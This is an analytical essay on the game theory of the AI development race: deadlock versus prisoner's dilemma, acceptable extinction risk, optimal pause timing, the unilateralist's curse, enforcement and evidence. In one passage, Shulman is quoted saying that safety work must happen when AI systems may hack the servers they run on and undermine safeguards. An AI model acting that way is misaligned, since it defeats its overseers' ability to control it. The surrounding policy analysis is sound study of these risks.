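The only change in the order of the outcomes is that unilateral racing starts above mutual restraint, then equals it, and ends below it, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual restraint beats mutual racing in every row, including the one that represents supporters of racing. The case against racing only widens that gap, from 1 to 4.

Yet two of the reasons that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing point towards deadlock. One is that the benefits of AGI would be enormous and it would be better to have them sooner. The other is that safety research may depend on having more capable systems to study, so slowing down would improve safety little. Somebody who accepted both could well score mutual racing above mutual restraint, and the table would then misstate that person's view, starting with its first row.

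Their arguments about risk could still persuade such a person. If mutual racing started at 3 and mutual restraint at 2, the same three adjustments would leave mutual restraint at 4, unilateral racing at 3 and mutual racing at 2, which is again a stag hunt. But the authors ask readers not to put much weight on the particular numbers, and without them we can't tell whether the adjustments are large enough. That depends on how dangerous a race is and how much safer a slower one would be.

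A later step in their argument is more open to objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if its opponent is certain to race whatever the state does. They consider that case unrealistic because, they argue, a state that holds back makes its opponent less likely to race. This is plausible if the opponent races out of fear, but an opponent with deadlock preferences would race even if it had nothing to fear, and the other side's restraint would only improve its chances of winning.

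## Valuing speed or victory above safety

A developer with nothing to fear from its rivals might still race because it wants the benefits of AI soon or because it wants to win. Wanting the benefits soon can lead to deadlock even if the developer does not care who comes first. Wanting to win leads to deadlock only if the developer expects to win or would lose little by coming second.

### Accepting risk for growth

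The model that Barnett cited on the Effective Altruism Forum deals with the first motive, valuing speed above safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used it to ask how much risk of extinction a planner with no rivals should accept for the growth that AI might bring.

In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner compares these using *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ*v* is less than *g*. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If AI adds 10 per cent to consumption at a 1 per cent risk, δ*v* is 0.06 and *g* is 0.10, so the planner goes ahead. At a 2 per cent risk, δ*v* is 0.12, so the planner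 never starts.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. Jones uses a standard one:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is consumption, and *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than death, which scores 0. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and well-being rises without limit as consumption grows. If γ is greater than 1, well-being can never exceed *ū*, however much people consume.

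How long the planner uses AI depends heavily on this parameter. At a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, a planner with log utility uses AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent.

A second version replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies at once or growth jumps to 10 per cent. Jones also tried a case in which consumption becomes infinite, and cases in which AI halves the death rate. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

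| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Growth alone justifies a large gamble only if γ is close to 1. Jones finds that case unappealing, because a planner with log utility (γ = 1) would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. At higher values of γ, even infinite consumption justifies only a few per cent risk of extinction.

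Longer life is different because it is measured in the same units as the risk. Jones's planner in effect discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, and half of that comes from the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. The planner would therefore accept up to a 25 per cent chance of losing everything in exchange for halving the death rate, even if nobody got richer.

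Jones also points out that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. If γ is 2, the formula gives somebody who consumes 100 times the American average a *v* of about 700, so a 10 per cent rise in consumption would justify an annual risk of only about 0.014 per cent. The heads of large AI companies are very rich, so if they accept a substantial risk to move faster, money is unlikely to be the whole reason. They would have to value something else, such as longer life, or have a γ near 1.

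### Accepting risk for a longer life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts longer life at the centre of the argument. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that everyone dies, raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if:

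(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In the simple calculation, he also assumes that the thousandth extra year of life is as valuable as the first. He relaxes this assumption in later versions, noting that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. Well before Bostrom's paper, Binder (2021) had made the same argument in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

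Jones's and Bostrom's limits are also deadlock thresholds for a developer that expects the same benefits whoever builds the AI, although neither sets out to model deadlock. For such a developer, *L* equals *W*, and the threshold from the philosophy teacher's essay becomes *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). In Bostrom's example, success adds 1,360 years and catastrophe takes away 40, which again gives 97 per cent. The essay's scores of 10 and −90 would give 10 per cent. The results differ only because the essay's example makes catastrophe nine times as bad as success is good, while Bostrom's makes success 34 times as good as catastrophe is bad.

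A few people have named the highest risk they would accept. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit the "Faust parameter" and sets it at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release had a 2 per cent chance of ending the world, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

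### Future people, consent and delay

Critics have objected to Bostrom's choice of whose lives to count. In *Full speed ahead!*, an online reply, Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. Counting them can change the answer completely. Suppose the alternative to launching now is to wait until the technology is safe, and everyone now alive dies before then. Launching now would give 8 billion people an extra 1,360 years each, but would risk the lives of everyone who might come later. Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each lived for 70 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 64,000.

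That result depends on future people getting the technology anyway. Jones's planner must either use AI or give it up for good, and caring about the future can then favour taking the risk. If γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite and halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. If the death rate does not fall, the same change in weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent.

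Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Nobody can opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström concedes that giving every person a veto would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. That is a guess about public opinion, but the calculation does measure people's years of life and mostly ignore what else they want. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar point, saying that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper explores one part of a plausible moral view, not the view Bostrom would endorse all things considered.

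These objections may justify regulation, but a developer that ignores future people and asks nobody's permission can still prefer mutual racing.

The option of a short delay is a more serious problem for the deadlock objection, because a delay can serve what the developer already wants. The 97 per cent limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered, but leaves that possibility out of the model. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing, and in 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

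Bostrom's timing model includes delay directly. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Launching at once is best only if the risk is below:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

This limit is 69 per cent if safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, about 19 per cent if it removes 10 per cent, and about 3.4 per cent if it removes half. Somebody who would rather take a 90 per cent risk than give up superintelligence for ever may therefore want to wait when the risk is only 20 per cent. Waiting a year exposes the average person to about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch, which is a small risk to accept if the launch becomes much safer in the meantime.

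At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about eight months if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and 2.6 years if it halves every year. Older people should be more impatient. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, then under the formula, somebody with 20 years left to live should launch at once at any risk below 32 per cent, while the limit for somebody with 60 years left is 13 per cent.

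Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI first exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. A developer that accepts this is in deadlock over slowing its research now but could gain from an agreement to pause later. It may well need such an agreement, because Bostrom estimates the leading developer's advantage at only a few months. Shulman made a similar point about company leaders who would want a year or two for safety work.

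A developer that values speed could still reject the pause because it fears that a temporary pause would become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the many ways a pause could go wrong. Anyone who expects 1,400 years of life from AI would lose a great deal under a permanent ban. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the eight-month delay adds less than a year to life expectancy, so a 1 in 1,300 chance of a permanent ban would cancel the gain. If the risk halves every year, the delay of 2.6 years is worth having unless the chance of a permanent ban is above about 12 per cent. So the developer's preference depends partly on how quickly it expects safety research to progress, and partly on how firmly the agreement fixes an end date.

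### Wanting to win

Suppose a developer cares mainly about who builds the AI, and scores winning at 10, losing at −10 and catastrophe at −90. The essay's model implies that this developer is never in deadlock if it has an even chance of winning. Raising the score for winning does not change this if the score for losing falls by the same amount, because with scores of 50 and −50, an even chance of winning is still worth zero on average.

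A developer that wants the fame of being first, and would not suffer much from coming second, could be in deadlock even with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Deadlock is also possible if a developer thinks it is likely to win. Let *k* be its estimate of its chance of winning when both race. Its average prize is then *E* = *kW* + (1 − *k*)*L*, and if *E* is positive, its deadlock threshold is *E*/(*E* + |*D*|). If it estimates its chance of winning at 70 per cent, the average prize is 7 − 3 = 4, and the threshold is 4/94, or about 4.3 per cent.

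| Believed chance of winning | Average prize | Deadlock threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 60% | 2 | 2.2% |
| 70% | 4 | 4.3% |
| 80% | 6 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10% |

The worse losing would be, the more confident of winning the developer has to be for deadlock to arise. If losing is worth −30, a 70 per cent chance of winning gives an average prize of −2, and the developer is not in deadlock at any level of risk. It would have to put its chances of winning above 75 per cent to be in deadlock.

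This kind of deadlock is even less likely when several companies compete. If losing is worth −10, a developer needs a better than even chance of winning, however many rivals it has. Five equally matched developers each have a 20 per cent chance and an average prize of −6. At most one developer can have a better than even chance, though several may believe they do.

### When both sides expect to win

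Suppose first that developer A has a 70 per cent chance of winning and developer B 30 per cent, and both know it. They agree the risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent. Mutual racing is worth about 1.2 to A and −6.6 to B, while mutual restraint is worth 0 to both. A therefore prefers mutual racing and is in deadlock, while B prefers mutual restraint and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that both sides believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each values mutual racing at about 1.2, so both are in deadlock. They cannot both be right, because the two chances add up to 140 per cent. Whatever the real odds are, the winner's 10 and the loser's −10 cancel out, and the risk of catastrophe lowers each side's expected payoff by 2.7. The race therefore leaves them 5.4 worse off in total, although each expects to gain from it.

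Political scientists call a similar problem mutual optimism, in which two states go to war because each expects to win. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued against the common assumption that rational states can be in deadlock, with no agreement available that both would prefer to fighting. Because war damages both sides, both would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement they expect it to produce. According to Fearon, an explanation of war therefore has to show why they fail to reach such an agreement.

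The same reasoning applies to A and B when they agree about the odds. A would refuse mutual restraint on its own, but B could offer something in return, such as money or a concession in another dispute. If B's offer raised A's payoff by 3 and lowered B's by 3, A would get 3 instead of 1.2 and B would get −3 instead of −6.6. A's deadlock therefore holds only if restraint comes without compensation. But if both sides expect to win, each wants compensation from the other, and they may not find a deal.

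Fearon thought disagreement about relative strength was an incomplete explanation, since rational leaders could compare what they know and correct their mistakes. They may fail to do this because each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it to get better terms. AI developers are in much the same position, since a company knows more about its unreleased models than its rivals do and could exaggerate the models' abilities in a negotiation. The evidence that would prove its strength might also help a rival catch up.

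This explanation needs care when applied to a race, because a fully rational developer would treat its rival's confidence as a sign that the rival knows something, and would become less sure of winning. If developers remain overconfident, the cause may be ordinary bias, which Fearon set aside, or selection, since people who expect to lose are less likely to start or invest in an AI company.

In Fearon's other main explanation, bargaining fails because one side would later have a reason to break the agreement. This commitment problem is close to the standard account of AI racing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay about states competing to build superintelligence, gives the commitment problem more weight than private information. If that also holds for the race itself, many rivals who seem determined to win would accept a suitable bargain but would need enforcement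 to make it last.

Fearon allows an exception for states that enjoy fighting, because they don't see war only as a loss. Developers who value speed are somewhat similar, since they believe racing would bring cures and growth sooner than restraint would. Learning their true odds of winning would therefore not change their preference. Two such developers have no shared loss to avoid, and neither has a reason to pay the other to slow down.

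## Developers who disagree, and degrees of restraint

Most of the examples so far gave every developer the same estimate of the danger. Real developers are unlikely to share one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The model in the philosophy teacher's essay can show what happens when developers disagree.

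### One optimist among three developers

Suppose three developers all score winning at 10, losing at −2 and catastrophe at −90. They differ only in the probability they assign to catastrophe, which is 1 per cent for the optimist, 7 per cent for the moderate and 20 per cent for the pessimist. The table shows the payoffs each would expect against a single rival, and the game the two would be playing if the rival ranked the outcomes the same way.

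| Developer | Unilateral racing | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Unilateral restraint | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (1%) | 9.0 | 0 | 3.1 | −2.9 | Deadlock |
| Moderate (7%) | 3.0 | 0 | −2.6 | −8.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Pessimist (20%) | −10.0 | 0 | −14.8 | −19.6 | Stag hunt |

If all three race, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. Mutual racing is then worth 1.1 to the optimist, −4.4 to the moderate and −16.4 to the pessimist, so none of them changes its ranking.

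The optimist and the moderate race whatever the others do. The pessimist would hold back if both of them did, but since they race, its payoff is −16.4 for racing and −19.6 for holding back, so it races too. In this one-sided deadlock, two of the three developers would prefer that nobody raced, and one of those two thinks the race has a one in five chance of ending in disaster.

If the optimist left the industry, the moderate would still race and the pessimist would still follow, but an enforced agreement between them would make both better off. While the optimist is racing, the same agreement would leave the moderate with −8.2 instead of −4.4. That result depends partly on the model's assumption that one racer is as dangerous as three. If a lone racer created half as much risk as three, the pessimist would gain from an agreement that left the optimist racing alone, getting −10.8 instead of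 −16.4. The moderate would still refuse, because it would get −5.1 instead of −4.4.

Some people in the industry describe themselves in the pessimist's terms. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the developers, has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him. But a moderate could truthfully give the same reason, and an optimist could give it as an excuse.

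One developer's decision to race does not always lead the others to race. In the "subversion" world that Roussel and colleagues describe, the front-runner fears catastrophe and its lead still gives it a good chance of winning, so it pauses even though the laggard races. Racing therefore spreads most easily among developers who are closely matched.

### When suspicion is enough

Developers may also race because they suspect that a rival is an optimist, even if none of them is. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how this can happen between two governments deciding whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both score 0. Each government knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. A government that builds alone makes a small gain before subtracting this cost, and one that does not build when its rival does suffers a large loss.

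Suppose that the gain is 0.4, the loss is 10 and a government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Governments with costs below 0.4 build whatever their rival does, and there is a 5 per cent chance of facing one. All the others would prefer that neither side built, as in a stag hunt. But if a government thinks its rival will build with probability *q*, it does better by building whenever its own cost is below:

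0.4(1 − *q*) + 10*q*

With *q* at 5 per cent, this limit is 0.88, so 11 per cent of possible governments build. Each side can work this out and raise its estimate of *q* to 11 per cent, which lifts the limit to about 1.46 and the share that builds to 18 per cent. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both governments build, although each is 95 per cent likely to think the best outcome is for neither to build.

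The spread reaches every possible government if the costs meet what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every cost *c*, the share of possible governments with a cost below *c*, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, must be at least *c*. In the example this product is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds. It would fail if 5 per cent of possible governments always built and all the rest had costs between 4 and 8. The rest could then keep holding back, because a 5 per cent chance of facing a builder would be too small to make any of them build. The distrust also has to be mutual, because the spread cannot start if both sides know one side's preferences.

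Strictly, the governments that always build in this model are in a prisoner's dilemma, since they too would prefer neither side building to both building. A rival in deadlock would have the same effect, because the others respond only to the chance that it will build. The more dangerous a developer thinks racing is, the more strongly it must suspect its rival before it will race. With the essay's scores, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 11 per cent will race if it thinks there is more than a 16 per cent chance that its rival will. At a risk of 15 per cent, the threshold is about 50 per cent, and at 20 per cent, it is about 68 per cent. A small suspicion therefore directly sways only developers who were already close to racing, and it leads the pessimist to race only if there are enough developers with risk estimates in between.

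Baliga and Sjöström show that talking can stop the spread. In their model, each government sends a nonbinding message, "dove" or "hawk", before it decides whether to build. In the equilibrium they construct, governments with high costs say "dove" and mean it. Governments with the lowest costs, including those that always build, also say "dove", because they want the other side to stay unarmed. Those slightly less eager to build say "hawk", because they care most about matching what the rival does. If both governments say "hawk", both hold back, and if only one does, both build. If both say "dove", each knows the other is not one of the slightly less eager governments, which breaks the chain of reasoning that led everyone to build. If governments that always build are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

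That is a reason for developers to talk even if they can't enforce what they say, but talk works here only because deadlock was a suspicion and not a fact. Developers also have little reason to take friendly words at face value. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler as an example of an insincere dove, because he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to keep it.

### The unilateralist's curse

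An optimistic developer can also decide the outcome without persuading or frightening anyone else into racing, since only one developer has to build the first superintelligence for it to affect everyone, if it does have that reach. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this kind of situation, in which each of several people can take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the step's value independently and may put it too high or too low. If they all act on their own estimates, someone takes the step whenever the highest estimate is positive, even if the average estimate is well below zero.

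Suppose the step has a true value of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person would take the step by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Nobody in this model is selfish or trying to beat a rival, so removing commercial motives for racing would not be enough to prevent a mistaken launch.

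The same arithmetic works against agreements that need everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If a pause had a true value of +1 and five developers all had to sign, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly refused.

For the deadlock objection, this means that the developer most eager to race may be wrong to prefer racing. The lowest of several risk estimates is likely to be too low, just as the winner of an auction is likely to have overestimated what the goods are worth. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position ask what the step is worth, assuming that theirs is the highest estimate of its value. They also suggest pooling information, holding a majority vote or deferring to an existing institution.

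An online reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that the curse applies in full only to people who naively follow their own judgment. A rational person would realise that their choice matters only if everyone else has decided against the step, which is evidence against it. But if everyone reasoned that way, nobody would act, and the others' inaction would no longer be evidence. In the equilibrium the essay describes, people who favour the step take it only some of the time. Suppose that 15 people each judge correctly three times in four, and that the step is as likely to be good as bad. By the essay's formulas, a bad step then goes ahead about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone follows their own judgment. With a majority vote, it would go ahead less than 2 per cent of the time.

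A vote among AI developers would probably do worse than that. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it, so a vote among those who did would be biased. Developers also read much of the same research, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If a developer accepts the danger because it values speed, it has not made an error that a vote could correct.

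These remedies also do little once a race has begun. A developer considering breaking a general pause should worry that it is the only one that thinks doing so is safe. But if its rivals are already racing, its decision no longer determines whether anyone builds.

### A year's delay and a permanent ban

The optimist, moderate and pessimist could choose only between racing and never building at all. Shulman's point that leaders who oppose a permanent ban might still welcome a joint delay of a year or two is probably the best reply to the deadlock objection. Shulman holds this position too, despite putting the chance of disaster from AI at 10 per cent or more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Shulman said that some safety work has to happen when AI systems may already be able to hack the servers they run on and undermine the safeguards. Having two years for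 that work instead of two months, Shulman argued, could make an enormous difference.

Suppose a developer values the safe arrival of advanced AI at 100, a catastrophe at 0 and each year of joint delay at −2. It thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent with no delay, 6 per cent after one year, 5 per cent after two and 4.5 per cent after three. With a one-year delay, its expected value is 94 − 2 = 92. The table also shows the expected values for a confident developer, which thinks each risk is a tenth as large, and for a worried one, which thinks each is twice as large.

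| Joint delay | Main developer | Confident developer | Worried developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 99 | 80 |
| One year | 92 | 97.4 | 86 |
| Two years | 91 | 95.5 | 86 |
| Three years | 89.5 | 93.6 | 85 |

The main developer prefers a joint delay of one or two years to racing, but not three. A year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 2 percentage points. The first year lowers it by 4 points, the second by 1 and the third by half a point. A two-year delay still beats racing because the gain from the first year outweighs the loss from the second, but adding a third year makes the delay worse than racing. For the confident developer, even the first year lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, so it prefers no delay.

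Which game the main developer is playing also depends on what it would get by racing alone. Suppose that safe arrival is worth 120 to whoever comes first and 80 to the other, which still averages 100. With a one-year delay, the developer expects 108 if it races alone, 92 if both delay, 90 if both race and 72 if it delays alone. This is the ranking in a prisoner's dilemma, and a two-year delay gives the same ranking. A three-year delay lowers only the payoff from mutual restraint, to 89.5, which is just below mutual racing and makes the ranking that of deadlock. The developer's beliefs, values and rivals are the same in all three cases.

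Barnett and Shulman could therefore both be right about the same company. The company could be in deadlock over a permanent ban, as the objection implies, and in a prisoner's dilemma over a one-year pause, as Shulman believed.

Shulman's reply is weaker for the confident developer, which is in deadlock at every length of delay in the table. A voluntary agreement can last only as long as its least willing necessary member will accept. The main developer and the worried one could agree on two years, but if they also needed the confident one, they would have to compensate it to agree on any delay.

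### How much restraint, and of what kind

Gan (2026) quantifies different degrees of restraint in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three. The model uses a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as an illustration, not an estimate.

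| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Under Gan's payoff formula, the rule that adds a year roughly doubles the companies' combined expected payoff, and the rule with no limit more than triples it. Companies that believed these figures would want a delay of over four years, much longer than the one or two years Shulman had in mind.

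The companies' preference depends heavily on the assumed danger. They gain from slowing down together as long as a month of delay lowers the total hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by more than 0.25 percentage points, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. At full speed, a month of delay lowers the hazard by 8.3 points. This reduction is proportional to the hazard, so if nothing else changed, a company that put the full-speed risk below about 4 per cent would want no joint delay. If it discounted future profits at 12 per cent a year instead of Gan's 3 per cent, it would want none at any risk below about 15 per cent.

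Restraint can also take the form of more safety work. Gan considers a rule that makes every company use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further, but the companies respond by racing harder, because each still gains as much as before from being early. A company might well accept a rule like this even if it refused any limit on its speed.

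The effect of restraint also depends on who else has to hold back. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In the comments on Sharpe's essay, Shulman opposed an early slowdown by the United States alone, arguing that it would narrow the American lead over China and leave less room to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Another commenter replied that China might feel less hurry if America paused, or might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought there was some truth in the point about copying but still expected the gap to close. Someone who opposes a pause by one country may therefore support the same pause if it covers both.

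Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock therefore needs to specify how long the restraint would last, at what stage of development it would come, and which rivals it would bind.

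## What enforcement, evidence and liability can change

Even if an agreement to hold back offers deadlocked developers nothing they want, enforcement might still fix the deadlock, depending on who does the enforcing.

### Penalties with and without consent

Suppose two developers both put the risk of catastrophe at 7 per cent and score winning at 10, losing at −2 and catastrophe at −90. Racing beats holding back by 3.0 if the rival holds back and by 5.6 if the rival races. A penalty above 5.6 on anyone who races makes holding back the better choice in both cases. Each developer then gets 0 instead of the −2.6 it would get if both raced, so both have reason to ask for the penalty.

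If both developers put the risk at 1 per cent, the gains from racing are 9.0 and 5.9. A penalty above 9.0 stops them too, but it leaves each with 0 instead of 3.1. Neither would agree to it beforehand, because by their own estimates it makes them worse off. Stopping them also takes a heavier penalty than stopping the first pair, and if inspectors catch only half of those who race, it has to exceed 18.

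A large enough penalty restrains developers in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock, but only those in a prisoner's dilemma would consent to it. The claim that enforcement cannot fix a deadlock therefore holds for voluntary pacts, which need that consent, but not for government regulation of companies, which can be imposed without it. Oye was writing about states, which have no central authority above them, whereas AI companies are subject to governments.

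Even states can sometimes force each other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, one by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang and the other by the AI Futures Project. Such a threat could in principle restrain a deadlocked state, because it works like a penalty and doesn't require the state to sign an agreement. But carrying it out could start a war, so the other side may not believe it.

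Monitoring, unlike punishment, is of little use in a deadlock. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick detection of cheating cannot save an agreement to slow down if the risk is below the deadlock threshold, which was 5 per cent a year in the earlier example. Above the threshold, an agreement can survive if rivals notice cheating soon enough. If firms discount future profits at 20 per cent a year, the agreement can withstand a detection delay of about eight months when the risk is a constant 6 per cent a year, and about four years when it is 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay, but this would help only firms that already prefer a joint slowdown.

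Even those firms do not always benefit from more transparency. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a related model in which faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If trust is only moderate, more transparency can therefore prevent an early halt, and only a much larger increase restores it. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race early on, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind can afford to wait. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, since a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

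A government strong enough to compel companies may not want to. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" in September 2026, giving as his reason that China would not. Taken at face value, his remark fits either a prisoner's dilemma between states or a deadlock. In both cases, a government that thinks like this will not use its power over companies until something changes between the states, and that change needs the states' consent.

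### Harm to outsiders

A government can justify regulating developers without showing that they are trapped, because a catastrophe would also harm people who never chose to race. The online essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) illustrates this by giving humanity its own score in the prisoner's dilemma, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The table adds a deadlock column, which swaps the developers' two middle scores.

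| | Each developer, prisoner's dilemma | Each developer, deadlock | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual restraint** | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Mutual racing** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Humanity's scores are the same in the deadlock as in the prisoner's dilemma. If these scores are right, the case for regulation is equally strong in both games, although the developers will resist regulation harder in a deadlock.

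Tan compares competing players with a "social planner" who counts the losses of both. In the earlier example, where the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, deploying costs 1 and each player loses 20 in a catastrophe, the planner deploys only if the prize is worth more than about 5.6. The two players enter deadlock at the same point, because the planner counts only their losses. Suppose outsiders would lose another 1,000 in a catastrophe and get none of the prize. Deployment would then benefit everyone taken together only if the prize exceeded about 117. At any prize between 5.6 and 117, both developers would rather race than hold back, even though racing would leave the world as a whole worse off.

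This argument depends on how dangerous AI is rather than on what developers prefer, and that danger still has to be established. Outsiders could also gain from AI, through cheaper goods or new medicines, and counting those gains would lower the figure of 117. A deadlocked developer might be right about the risk. Compulsion gives the decision to a regulator, whose estimate of the risk could be too high or too low.

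National regulators may also overlook much of the harm. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that a state's dangerous technologies threaten people in adversary and neutral countries as well as its own citizens. For example, criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed. A regulator that counted only harm to its own citizens would allow too much risk, even if it judged the danger correctly.

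Knowing which game the developers are playing can still help a regulator choose its tools. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than a critical size, but in larger markets they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the chance that AGI ends in disaster on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another.

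Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. That worry fits best in a prisoner's dilemma, where the regulated companies gain from slowing down together. In a deadlock they lose from slowing down, although they could still profit from rules that kept new competitors out.

### Evidence and the deadlock threshold

Evidence can make a deadlocked developer want an agreement, which a penalty cannot do. With the same scores, the deadlock threshold is a 4.3 per cent probability that racing would end in catastrophe. A developer that starts at 1 per cent crosses it after seeing evidence at least 4.4 times as likely if racing would end in catastrophe as if it would not. A developer that starts at 0.1 per cent needs evidence ten times as strong.

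If a developer's values are the reason for the deadlock, the evidence also has to be stronger. A developer that considers catastrophe only as bad as winning is good has a threshold of about 29 per cent. If it started from a probability of 1 per cent, it would need evidence about 40 times as likely to appear if the danger were real as if it were not.

Crossing the threshold does not end the race, because between 4.3 and 10 per cent the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence can secure their consent to an agreement, but they still need enforcement to make it hold.

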